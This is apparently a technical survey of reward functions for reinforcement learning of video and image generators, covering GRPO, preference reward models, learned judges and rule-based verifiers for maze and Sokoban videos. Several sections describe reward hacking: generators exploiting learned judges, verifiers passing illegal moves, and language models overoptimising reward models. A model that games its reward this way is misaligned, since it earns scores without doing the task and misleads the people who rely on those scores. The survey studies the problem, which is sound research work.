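# What a reward function needs when reinforcement learning trains video and image generators: verifiability, density and decomposability

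## How video generators are trained with rewards

A video generator is a model that turns a text prompt into a video. Many generators also support image-to-video generation, in which they take an image, typically as the first frame, and continue the scene from there. Developers first train a generator on a very large collection of videos with text. After this training, it can make a wide range of plausible footage, but a given video may not follow its instructions or respect physical constraints. Developers therefore adapt the generator further in a phase called post-training. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes post-training methods that shape behaviour indirectly, for instance through further example videos, from those that evaluate outputs and optimise the generator against the evaluation.

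In reinforcement learning, the generator produces videos, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring videos more likely. The score is the only information about the task that the generator gets at this stage. For example, if the score measures only smooth motion, a generator trained on videos of a ball rolling through a maze will get better at smooth motion, whether or not the ball reaches the end.

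### From noise to video

Most recent video generators use a technique called flow matching. During ordinary training, the procedure takes a real video x₀ (in a compressed numerical form) and a sample of pure random noise x₁, and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean video, at t = 1 it is pure noise, and at t = 0.25 it is three parts video to one part noise. The model receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the video to the noise, x₁ − x₀. To make a new video, a sampler starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in small steps, called denoising steps, until t reaches 0.

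In the standard design, each denoising step revises all the frames of the video together, so the early steps produce a blurred version of the whole clip rather than its opening seconds.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that came from language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to flow matching, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts over 200 papers in the line of work that followed. The usual sampler causes two problems for GRPO because it is deterministic, meaning that the starting noise fixes everything that follows. First, GRPO makes some denoising steps more probable and others less so, but a deterministic sampler has no convenient probabilities to change. Each mixture of noise and data leads to exactly one next mixture, and calculating a probability density takes a lot of computation.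 Second, GRPO learns by comparing attempts, and these vary little when only the starting noise differs.

*Flow-GRPO* adds fresh random noise at every denoising step and corrects the direction of the step to compensate. In theory, the mixtures at each value of t then have the same overall distribution as under the deterministic sampler. Each step now follows a bell curve around the generator's predicted next mixture, and a short formula gives the probability of any particular step. When Liu and colleagues trained an image generator to render text, a noise setting of 0.1 slowed learning and 0.7 sped it up. Raising it to 1.0 brought no further gain, and still more noise damaged the images until the reward fell to zero.

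Three later methods all still need a reward, but two of them work without the random sampler that this form of GRPO requires. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler, perturbs the starting noise to get nearby attempts, and uses the distances between them in place of the missing probabilities. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) needs neither the random sampler nor the probabilities, and contrasts good and bad outputs within the ordinary training objective. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) stays closer to the original method. It randomises one denoising step per group of videos and leaves the others deterministic, which gives the reward function cleaner videos to score.

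### One GRPO update

An update starts from a prompt and, in image-to-video, a first frame. The current generator makes several complete videos for that prompt. Each video is a rollout, and the rollouts for the same prompt form a group. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of 8 videos, and *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of 16. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so *Wan-R1* uses 30 denoising steps per video during training and 50 at evaluation.

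The reward function then scores each finished video, and the procedure converts the scores into advantages. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose a group of four videos shows a ball in a maze, and each video's reward is the fraction of the route that the ball gets right. The invented rewards below have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.33.

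| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the whole route is right | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.51 |
| 2: a wrong turn past the middle | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.30 |
| 3: a wrong turn near the start | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.90 |
| 4: another wrong turn near the start | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.90 |

Rollout 2 fails to solve the maze but still has a positive advantage because its reward is above the group's average. Advantages depend only on how the rewards in a group compare, so doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each would leave the last column unchanged. The division also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 yield the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, namely +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for improving the generator.

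Next comes the change to the generator itself. For every denoising step in every rollout, the procedure divides the probability of that step under the updated generator by its probability under the generator that made the rollout. Call this ratio ρ. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over all rollouts and steps:

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

When the advantage is positive, the first term grows with ρ, so the update makes the steps of a good rollout more probable. A negative advantage makes the steps of a bad rollout less probable. The generator's prediction at each step therefore shifts towards where the random noise carried the good rollouts and away from where it carried the bad ones. The clip function limits the gain from changing these probabilities on the evidence of one group. *Wan-R1* sets ε to 0.2, so the gain from a good rollout stops growing once its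 steps are 1.2 times as probable as before, and the gain from suppressing a bad one stops growing once its steps are 0.8 times as probable.

The last term, the KL penalty, compares the generator with a frozen reference model using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Both models describe a denoising step as a bell curve of the same width, so the divergence is the squared distance between their predicted next mixtures, divided by twice the variance of the added noise. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, and both video teams use 0.04 as their standard value. The penalty is meant to let the reward change what the generator does without weakening its general ability to make coherent pictures. The image experiments in *Flow-GRPO* give some evidence that it also limits reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the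 achievement it was meant to measure.

The reward function scores only the finished video, after the last denoising step. Standard Flow-GRPO then copies that video's advantage to every denoising step that produced it, whether the step settled the layout of the scene or sharpened a texture.

No gradient passes through the reward. The training procedure uses the score only as a number to weight changes in probability, without computing how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. A reward function can therefore count objects, run a search algorithm, compare two lists of moves or return only 0 or 1, which is why a rule-checking program can serve as a reward. However, the generator gets no information about why a video scored badly, only that others in its group scored better.

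### Supervised fine-tuning as the starting point

GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the generator already produces at least occasionally. Both video teams therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example solutions with the ordinary flow matching objective. Zhu and colleagues start reinforcement learning from the resulting model and use a frozen copy of it as the reference model for the KL penalty.

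*Wan-R1* shows how much reinforcement learning can depend on prior SFT. Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open generator, with and without SFT beforehand. Without SFT, the trained generator matched the reference route in 0.0% of mazes and reached the goal in 2.8%. With SFT, it matched the route in 61.1% and reached the goal in 75.0%. Their explanation, which follows from the advantage formula, is that the untuned generator so rarely makes useful progress in a maze that the rewards within a group provide little information. SFT alone had already reached 33.3% exact matches on regular mazes, so the 61.1% reflects both imitation and reward.

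### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

Two kinds of reward are common in training language models. For a preference reward, people choose between pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a preference reward model learns from their choices to predict which answers people would prefer. Its prediction is the reward for new answers. For a verifiable reward, a program checks the answer objectively, for example by comparing a calculation with the known result or by running tests on code. Preference rewards can cover any prompt on which people have opinions, including requests for a poem, but verifiable rewards need a task for which someone can write down what counts as correct.

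*Flow-GRPO* trains image generators with both learned and rule-based rewards, in separate experiments. One experiment uses PickScore, a model trained on human comparisons of images that returns one overall score for quality and fit to the prompt. In another, an object detector counts the objects in the image, and a rule sets the reward to 1 minus the counting error as a fraction of the number requested. An image with three giraffes earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. The detector and the rule together form a verifier, a procedure that extracts facts from an output and checks them against rules or a reference.

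### Puzzles with checkable answers

Experiments on video need tasks that a verifier can check, and they often use the same three kinds of puzzle. Zhu and colleagues generate all three with code, so every puzzle has a known solution. They use 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples of each kind.

In a maze, the video must connect a start to a goal without crossing walls. The grids range from 7×7 to 21×21 cells, and a shortest-path search supplies the reference solution. The video draws a line through the corridors. Liu and colleagues in *Wan-R1* instead show an object such as a coloured ball that moves through the maze. They take their puzzles from VR-Bench, a benchmark of 7,920 videos that *Reasoning via Video* (2025) introduced, which includes regular, irregular and three-dimensional mazes, fields of traps, and Sokoban. (The name Wan-R1 needs some care: in Zhu and colleagues' results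 table it labels a model from *Reasoning via Video* that had SFT only.)

A FlowFree puzzle starts with pairs of coloured dots on a grid, which ranges from 5×5 to 8×8. The solver must join each pair with a path of its colour so that the paths fill every cell without overlapping. The program generates a puzzle by finding one path that visits every cell, cutting it into segments, colouring each segment, and hiding everything except the ends. FlowFree is harder than a maze of similar size because a path that looks sensible locally can still make the puzzle unsolvable by cutting off an empty cell elsewhere.

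Sokoban is a warehouse game in which a player pushes boxes onto target cells. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner, can't be undone. Zhu and colleagues use puzzles with one to three boxes and solutions of at most 60 moves, and they find the shortest solution with a breadth-first search.

A video can be a solution to such a puzzle because its frames can represent the game's successive states. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) calls this a chain of frames, by analogy with the chain of thought that language models write to work through a problem. In Zhu and colleagues' training data, each move takes exactly one frame change, so a program can convert a Sokoban video into a list of moves up, down, left and right.

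Papers agree less on what the video must get right. *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) accepts a solution only if it reaches the goal and every transition obeys the rules. The paper shows why the second condition is needed with a clip in which Seedance 2.5, a commercial generator, reaches the required arrangement through physically impossible moves. The Sokoban test of Zhu and colleagues also covers all frames, but their conditions for Maze and FlowFree (a connected path, a filled grid) describe a finished picture. *Wan-R1* reports both exact match, which requires the ball to follow the shortest route step for step, and success rate, which requires only that it reach the goal.

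### Three requirements for the reward

In *Wan-R1*, Liu and colleagues name three properties that a reward for video should have. They present these as design goals, before their experiments.

- Verifiability: the reward must reflect real success at the task and not superficial visual quality.
- Density: the reward should give the update more to work with than pass or fail, which under GRPO means that it should differ between rollouts even when all of them fail.
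- Decomposability: the reward should score distinct aspects of performance separately, so that a good result on one does not pass for a good result on another.

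## Why preference rewards built for text do not carry over directly to video

In *Wan-R1*, Liu and colleagues argue against taking the preference reward from language models and training it on videos. They reason that a video is a high-dimensional, continuous output, whereas a text is a string of discrete symbols, and that success in a video is often spatial and temporal, such as when a ball has to be in the right places in the right order. They conclude that a generator can exploit a learned judge of video more easily than a language model can exploit a learned judge of text.

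Both premises are true of maze videos, but whether the conclusion follows depends on how a learned judge turns a video into a score. The judge can be a preference reward model or a vision-language judge, which is a general model that takes text and images or video as input and is prompted to score outputs. *Wan-R1* calls both reward models but tests only a vision-language judge.

### From choices to scores

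A preference reward model learns a function r that assigns a number to an output, given the prompt. The standard way to train it is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into a ranking. It assumes that people prefer output A to output B with the following probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts r until the choices people made are as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so no particular score means "correct". If annotators compare two videos in which a ball gets lost in a maze, one can still win, perhaps because it is sharper.

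Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose group also produced *Flow-GRPO* but not *Wan-R1*, applied this method to video in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They collected 16,000 prompts, used 12 text-to-video generators to make 108,000 videos, and formed 182,000 pairs of videos that shared a prompt. Three annotators independently judged each pair, choosing the first video, the second or a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. Another reviewer settled disagreements. The resulting reward model, VideoReward, is a fine-tuned vision-language model with two billion parameters.

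The same annotators also rated each video from 1 to 5. Reward models trained on their choices predicted held-out preferences better than models trained on their ratings, at every training set size. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because people can often rank two videos to which they would give the same rating.

The plain Bradley–Terry model often assigned quite different scores to two videos that annotators had called equal. This would do harm under GRPO, which magnifies small differences within a group. VideoReward therefore uses a version of the model that allows a tie as a third outcome. With the chosen setting, two videos with equal scores tie with a probability of two thirds, and each wins with a probability of one sixth. The score differences for tied pairs then clustered around zero.

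On a new set of 26,500 video pairs, VideoReward picked the video people preferred 73.6% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### What changes when the pairs are videos

A reward model for text normally processes every word of an answer. VideoReward receives two frames per second, each reduced to about 448 by 448 pixels, so it gets about ten frames from a five-second clip. If a ball passes through a wall between two of these frames, the first shows it on one side and the second shows it on the other, but neither shows how it got there. In the Sokoban videos of Zhu and colleagues, where each move takes a single frame change, a model that sampled at this rate would miss most of the moves. Liu and colleagues found that more frames and a higher resolution generally improved the reward model, so denser sampling would remove part of the problem but require more computation.

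The questions annotators answer matter as much as the frames. In the VideoReward guidelines, visual quality includes clarity, detail and aesthetic appeal. Motion quality covers stability, naturalness and agreement with physical laws, and match with the prompt covers the subjects, their actions, the setting, the style and the camera movement. Under these guidelines, an annotator could mark a video down because a ball melts into a wall, but no criterion covers whether the ball took the correct turn. The overall score is the average of the three aspects, so two thirds of it concerns how the video looks and moves.

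Every pair in the training data compares videos from two different generators. The 12 generators date from mid-2023 to late 2024 and produce videos of different resolutions and lengths, so a reward model can probably get many pairs right by recognising the look of the better generator. GRPO requires a finer comparison between videos from a single generator, which share a look and may differ mainly in what happens. High accuracy on pairs from different generators therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy on pairs from the same generator.

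Reward models also become less accurate as generators improve. VideoScore, an earlier reward model trained on short, low-resolution clips, picked the preferred video 71.7% of the time on a benchmark made mostly from older generators. On the newer videos collected for VideoReward, its accuracy was 50.2%, about the same as chance. Reinforcement learning can produce a similar shift within a single training run, because the generator changes while the reward model stays fixed.

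Finally, people often disagree about which of two videos is better. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators compared pairs of videos and also marked single videos as pass or fail on a stated criterion. They agreed on 54.7% of the comparisons and 77.3% of the single-video labels.

These two percentages exaggerate the difference, because people who guess agree more often when there are fewer possible answers. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35 for comparisons and 0.49 for pass-or-fail labels. These values imply that guessing alone would have produced about 30% agreement on comparisons and about 55% on pass-or-fail labels. The pass-or-fail labels are still more consistent after the correction, but both kinds are noisy. Lian and colleagues did not collect labels for text, so their figures do not show that people disagree more about videos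 than about written answers.

The proposed remedy is to collect only pass or fail labels, then pair any video that passed with any that failed, even if their prompts differ. Reward models trained on these pairs were about as accurate as those trained on pairs from the same prompt (76.7% against 76.8% for physical plausibility and deformed subjects, on videos like those in training). This brings the reward a little closer to a check on success, because annotators judge each video against a criterion instead of against another video.

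### A vision-language judge as the reward

To test learned judges, Liu and colleagues replaced the reward in *Wan-R1* with scores from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open vision-language model. The judge received each generated video with a prompt describing the maze's rules, then wrote a step-by-step analysis and gave a score. The results below are for regular mazes, and the last column shows how much of the reference route the ball completed before its first error.

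| Training | Exact match | Success rate | Route completed before first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (the starting point) | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the Qwen judge | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the route | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

Reinforcement learning with the judge made the generator worse. The exact-match and success percentages are all consistent with a test set of 72 mazes. If the set was that size, the generator matched the reference route in 24 mazes before reinforcement learning, 8 after training with the judge, and 44 after training with the route-based reward. The fall from 24 to 8 is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of mazes, although the particular training run may have contributed to it.

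One measure, step deviation, improved. It measures how much longer a route is than the shortest one, and it fell from 10.3 to 2.2, below the 5.2 achieved with the route-based reward. The generator seems to have learned to move the ball directly, but often to the wrong place.

This would fit the explanation in the main text of *Wan-R1*, where the generator learns to show a ball moving smoothly along plausible but incorrect paths, and the judge rewards the motion without checking the route. The appendix describes a different failure, in which the judge gave a perfect score of 1.0 to a video with visible glitches and wrote that there were "no glitches, noise, or artifacts present". A better prompt might get the judge to check the route, but the missed glitches suggest that it can't see well enough, or that its written analysis doesn't depend much on what it sees.

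Liu and colleagues call the result reward hacking, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this. If the generator was exploiting the judge, the judge's scores should have risen during training while exact match fell. The paper does not plot the two together. The scores may instead have been close to random. If the judge gave nearly every video in a group a high score, GRPO would have magnified whatever differences remained and pushed the generator in arbitrary directions. Both explanations are reasons not to use this judge as a reward, but only the first supports the claim that video judges are especially easy for generators to exploit.

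The experiment is also narrow: it tests one small judge, a general model not trained to assess mazes, on one type of puzzle. It does not test a larger judge, a reward model trained on people's choices between maze videos, or a comparable task in text. The results give good reason not to use an off-the-shelf judge of this size for mazes, but much weaker reason to reject learned rewards for video in general.

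### How image generators exploit learned rewards

The evidence of reward hacking is more direct for image generators, where training takes less compute and researchers can track many measures at once. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards in separate runs and tracked both the reward in use and a set of other scores.

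One of the rewards was HPS, a model of human preferences that mostly reflects aesthetic appeal. During training, the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score both rose, while measures of whether the image contained the right objects fell. Backgrounds grew more vivid and colours more saturated until the images no longer looked real. Soon after 1,200 training steps, the measurements collapsed.

A second reward came from a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The generator trained on this reward drifted towards plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle, and its scores for aesthetics and human preference fell. Using an object detector as the reward had much the same effect, so this type of hacking is not limited to learned judges of quality. Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier, but the colours remained too strong.

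Under every reward, the generators also produced broken structures: bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and in one case a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that the rewards did not detect such defects. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one visibly defective image and one without a visible defect, and counted how often each reward model scored the image without the defect higher. A tie counts as half in the last column.

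| Reward model | Sound image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (human preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned judge of prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and prompt match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |

HPS did little better than chance, and a general aesthetic score did worse than chance, at 0.42. The prompt-match judge gave both images the same score in about three quarters of the pairs. Under GRPO, such ties mean that a defect is not penalized. These rewards therefore miss a large and common class of errors from the start, even before training exploits any obscure weakness in them.

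Liu and colleagues report a related problem in video, where VideoReward can keep giving high scores when people see a marked decline in quality. They attribute this to the reward being differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how the score would change with each pixel and adjust the pixels to raise it. This may explain some cases, but it can't be the full explanation, because Hong and colleagues' generators also hacked their rewards when trained with reinforcement learning, which uses the score only as a number.

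*SoliReward* traces a cause to how preference models learn. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model only has to score good videos higher than bad ones. The scores of good videos can differ by any amount, so the model may give some of them extremely high scores because of an incidental feature, such as a certain kind of lighting. Lian and colleagues call these reward spikes and argue that a generator will move towards them. To prevent this, they add pairs in which both videos were rated good and penalise the reward model for any difference between the two scores.

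An invented group of four videos shows how this works with advantages.

| Video | Score with a spike | Advantage | Score without a spike | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | −3 | −0.90 | −3 | −1.00 |
| Fails | −3 | −0.90 | −3 | −1.00 |
| Passes | 1 | +0.30 | 1.8 | +0.92 |
| Passes, and has the incidental feature | 5 | +1.51 | 2.2 | +1.08 |

With the spike, the update reinforces the video with the incidental feature five times as strongly as an ordinary good video, whereas without it the two count almost equally. This benefit depends on the group containing failures. In a group of three ordinary good videos and one with the feature, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73 with or without the spike, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any gap in reward to the same size. The extra pairs should therefore help less as the generator improves and failures become rare.

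The change improved the results of training. Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, with each version of the reward model and measured how plausible the people in its videos were, using VBench2's human fidelity score. The score rose from 0.843 before reinforcement learning to 0.869 after training with the plain reward model, and to 0.900 after training with the version that used the extra pairs. The two reward models were almost equally accurate at telling good videos from bad (77.6% and 78.3%), so their accuracy alone gave little reason to expect such different outcomes.

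The same generator still produced deformed bodies and physically impossible events after training on VideoReward's score for motion quality. The motion score more likely gave the generator too little useful guidance than was hacked, because the generator trained on it ended with a lower motion score (0.16) than the one trained on the *SoliReward* model (0.33).

### Is text any safer?

Language models also exploit their reward models, so the problem is not specific to images or video. The classic demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Because repeated human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's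 score rose at first and then fell.

Any difference between video and text may therefore be one of degree, and none of the experiments here measures how large it is. *Wan-R1* contrasts video with text whose correctness a program can check. Arithmetic and code fit that description, but the summaries and advice for which people mainly use preference rewards do not. A maze video has a correct answer, so in that respect it is an easier case than a summary or a piece of advice.

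The first premise, that outputs are high-dimensional and continuous, matters less than it seems to. Ten frames at VideoReward's resolution contain about six million colour values, but there are also far more possible texts of a few hundred words than training could explore. Continuity does add a danger, because following a reward model's gradient may raise the score through pixel changes too small to see. Text has no equivalent, since words change in whole steps. But GRPO does not follow that gradient, and the failures that Hong and colleagues found (garish colours, simple scenes and extra limbs) are plainly visible. The reward models gave these images high scores because they had not learned to penalise such faults.

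The second premise is stronger. A learned judge of a maze video has to locate the ball in frame after frame, compare its path with the walls, and detect a single illegal step in a clip that otherwise looks fine. Sampling only a few frames per second discards some of the evidence. Labels about appearance and general motion give a preference model little training signal for using the rest. These defects come from how people build the judges, and better designs could in principle reduce them.

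### Larger judges and narrower questions

One proposal is to make the reward model larger. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Each model is asked whether a generated image is better than a reference image, and the reward is the probability that it answers "yes". Wu and colleagues say that the large models keep a high reward variance during training, "proving their resistance to hacking".

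The variance is weak evidence for this. A generator's rewards will become more alike if it finds one trick and repeats it, but also if it learns to do the task well every time. Reward models also differ in how widely they spread their scores, so a larger variance under a larger model may partly reflect its scoring scale. A direct test would track human ratings alongside the reward throughout training and look for a point where the two diverge.

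*RewardDance* also reports human ratings of the finished generators. These are more persuasive, because people would not have rated a generator higher if it had only learned to exploit flaws in its reward model. For the image generator Seedream 3.0, the rating for match with the prompt was 74.1 before reinforcement learning, 74.9 after training with the 1-billion-parameter reward model and 84.8 with the largest. For text-to-video with Seedance 1.0, the trained generator's share of comparisons won minus its share lost rose from 28% with the smallest reward model to 49% with the largest.

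But the ratings measure how well the output matches a description, and Wu and colleagues left motion to future work. They also trained with a method that, unlike GRPO, passes gradients through the reward. Their result makes it plausible that a judge with far more than seven billion parameters would do better on mazes, but they did not test this.

Lian and colleagues found a smaller benefit from larger reward models than *RewardDance* did. On videos from unfamiliar generators, their reward model, which judges physical plausibility and checks for deformed subjects, was correct 77.7% of the time with 1 billion parameters, 81.4% with 8 billion and 81.7% with 14 billion. They suggest that the largest model had too little training data to use its capacity. In *RewardDance*, accuracy on unfamiliar images rose from 71.9% with 8 billion parameters to 80.9% with 26 billion. Because the two papers used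 different data and tasks, their results don't show at what size accuracy stops improving.

Another proposal is to ask a judge a narrower question. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the same model that failed in *Wan-R1*, and asked it only whether an image contained unrealistic defects. They refined the question's wording automatically, using about 200 example images. The reward was the probability of "no" relative to "yes". ArtifactReward scored the sound image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs described above (an accuracy of 0.80), more than any reward model in the comparison.

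ArtifactReward also helped in training. When Hong and colleagues added it to HPS, the realism score on WISE, a benchmark for image generators, rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. That fall matters little if the earlier score came partly from excessive colour. With the object detector in place of HPS, realism rose from 0.41 to 0.56.

This result weakens the broadest reading of the *Wan-R1* experiment. Whether the same small model is a useful judge depends on the question and on whether someone has tested the prompt against labelled examples. Finding a defect in a single image is easier than following a route through a video, so the success may not transfer to mazes. The judge also still ranks the defective image higher in 39 of 202 pairs, and a generator could exploit such errors if training continues long enough.

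### When preference is the target

The objections so far assume that the generator's task has a right answer, but much of what people want from video generators has none. If a user asks for a melancholy shot of a harbour in the rain, most of what matters is whether people like the result, and preference data measures that fairly directly.

Preference rewards have had some success with video. Liu and colleagues used VideoReward to rank pairs of videos, then trained a generator to favour the winners with direct preference optimisation, which learns from ranked pairs and, unlike GRPO, does not generate new rollouts. Human reviewers who compared videos from before and after training confirmed that they had improved. However, excessive training damaged video quality, and the team limited the damage by updating only a small set of added parameters.

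A generator can still hack the reward when preference is the target, because the reward is a model's prediction of what people would choose. The oversaturated images that HPS encouraged are failures even when judged only on taste. To correct this, developers can show new outputs to people during training, stop when the ratings no longer follow the reward, and retrain the reward model on the outputs it scored too highly. For a maze, more accurate predictions of preference would not be enough, since people may sincerely prefer the better-looking of two wrong routes.

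## Verifiability: making the reward track task success

Papers on video reasoning use "verifiable" in two senses. A reward can be verifiable because a fixed procedure computes it, so anyone can rerun it and get the same score, or because it agrees with real success at the task. Liu and colleagues mean agreement with success when they name verifiability as a requirement in *Wan-R1*, but when they call a particular reward verifiable, they usually mean that a procedure computes it without a learned judge.

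A reward can be computable by a program without tracking task success, or the reverse. A program can compute the average brightness of a video exactly, but brightness doesn't show whether a ball got through a maze. A person who watches the video frame by frame will usually judge the maze correctly, but nobody can rerun that judgement as a program. Below, "verifiable reward" means only a reward that a verifier computes. Each verifier needs separate evidence that its reward agrees with task success.

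### How a verifier can be wrong

A verifier's errors can come from how it extracts facts, from its rule, or from its reference if it uses one. The table shows these parts for four tasks.

| Task | Extraction | Rule | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show four giraffes | An object detector counts the giraffes | Deduct the counting error | The number in the prompt |
| Write a sentence in an image | A text reader transcribes the image | Compare the two strings | The requested sentence |
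| Move a ball through a maze | A tracker follows the ball | Compare two routes, or check each move against the walls | The shortest route, or none |
| Walk a robot to a chair | A 3D estimator recovers the camera's path | Measure the distance between two paths | The path of a real robot |

Detectors, text readers and 3D estimators are often learned models, so a verifiable reward may still depend on machine learning. Unlike a general judge, however, each of these models performs a narrow task, and people can check its output.

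A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a video that failed the task, and a false rejection when it rejects a video that succeeded. False acceptances matter most when success is rare. Before reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues' generator solved 2.4% of FlowFree puzzles. If a verifier passed 2% of the failures, every 1,000 videos would include 24 real successes and about 20 false acceptances, so nearly half of the rewarded videos would be wrong. In their mazes, where 66.1% of videos succeeded before training, the same error rate would make only about 1% of the rewarded videos wrong.

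False rejections also do harm under GRPO, because the update suppresses whatever scores below the group's average. Suppose two videos in a group of eight solve a maze, but the verifier accepts only one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the accepted video gets an advantage of +2.65. The other correct video gets −0.38, the same as a video in which the ball never leaves the start.

Developers can measure false rejections by running the verifier on videos they know to be correct. Zhang and colleagues use this test when they build their verifiers. A coding agent writes a program for each task from a few general rules and revises it until it accepts every reference video. The test catches only false rejections, since a program that accepted every video would also pass. Measuring false acceptances requires videos with known mistakes.

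### From a moving ball to a list of steps

Liu and colleagues take their extraction method and path metrics from *Reasoning via Video*, the source of their VR-Bench puzzles. Each puzzle comes with the ball's position in the first frame. A standard object tracker starts there and records the ball's centre in later frames. If the tracker loses the ball, the procedure reuses the last known position. The output is the ball's path.

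To remove the effect of speed, the procedure next places a fixed number of equally spaced points along the reference route, the shortest route found by breadth-first search. It then finds where the ball was after travelling the same distances and compares the positions pair by pair. Exact match is 1 if every pair agrees and 0 otherwise. Tracked positions rarely coincide to the pixel, so two points must count as equal when they are close enough.

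This procedure can reject successes and accept failures. If the tracker loses the ball halfway through a perfect video, the recorded line ends there and the verifier rejects the video. Removing speed is sensible when the ball only pauses, but it can also hide a jump, because a ball that vanishes and reappears further along a straight corridor leaves the same line as one that rolled there.

Such jumps do happen. The evaluation in *Reasoning via Video* found balls that disappear and reappear, among other failures. In one example from *VBVR-Pro* (2026), which covers a wider set of visual reasoning tasks, a generator placed the moving figure at disconnected points of a maze. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the figure moved more coherently.

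In Sokoban, the tracker follows only the player, so a video in which the player walks the reference route but the boxes never move could pass the exact-match test.

### Matching a route or checking the rules

Even with perfect tracking, whether a video passes depends on the test. Suppose a ball starts in the top-left cell of a 3×3 maze and must reach the bottom-right cell. Corridors run all the way round the edge, and the centre cell opens only to the cell below it and the cell on its right. The search returns the route right, right, down, down. The table shows the results of applying four possible tests to four videos.

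| Moves of the ball | Same route as the reference | Ends at the goal | Legal, and ends at the goal | Legal, and as short as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, down, down | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Down, down, right, right | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Down, down, right, up, right, down | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Right, down through a wall, right, down | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

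The exact-match test rejects two legal solutions. If the task is only to reach the goal, both should pass. If the task is to take a shortest route, as in VR-Bench, the six-move route should fail, but the other four-move route should still pass. *Wan-R1* adds partial credit for the correct opening part of a route, but both alternatives would earn none because they leave the reference at the first move.

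Ties for the shortest route are most likely in TrapField, where the ball crosses open ground and has to avoid traps. An open 5×5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, although traps would block many of them. VR-Bench can store several reference routes for a puzzle, but it picks the one closest in length to the generated route, and this rule cannot choose between routes of equal length.

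VR-Bench's success rate counts any route that reaches the goal, even if it crosses walls or takes detours. Sora 2, a commercial generator, reached the goal in 75.0% of regular mazes but matched the reference route in only 1.4%. Its successful routes were on average about four times as long as the shortest possible ones.

Zhu and colleagues avoid both problems in principle by separating success from similarity to the reference. Their method, VideoRLVR, uses a program that converts the video into symbols and checks them against the rules of the game. In a maze, any connected path between the two markers passes if it crosses no wall, even if the search found a different path.

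Accounts differ on how strictly the program applies these rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, it judges mazes and FlowFree from the final frame alone and passes Sokoban videos in which up to half of the moves are illegal. Zhu and colleagues don't mention this allowance for Sokoban when they describe the program. If Zhang and colleagues are right, some of the Sokoban successes that Zhu and colleagues report contain illegal moves.

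A loose test can pass far more videos than a strict one. Zhang and colleagues tested a generator that, like most, revises all frames together. Of its Sokoban videos, 98.2% reached the goal state, but only 50.8% followed every rule. A goal-only test would therefore have accepted about 96% of the videos that failed the strict test. For a generator that produces frames in order, the success rate was only 0.5 percentage points lower under the strict test.

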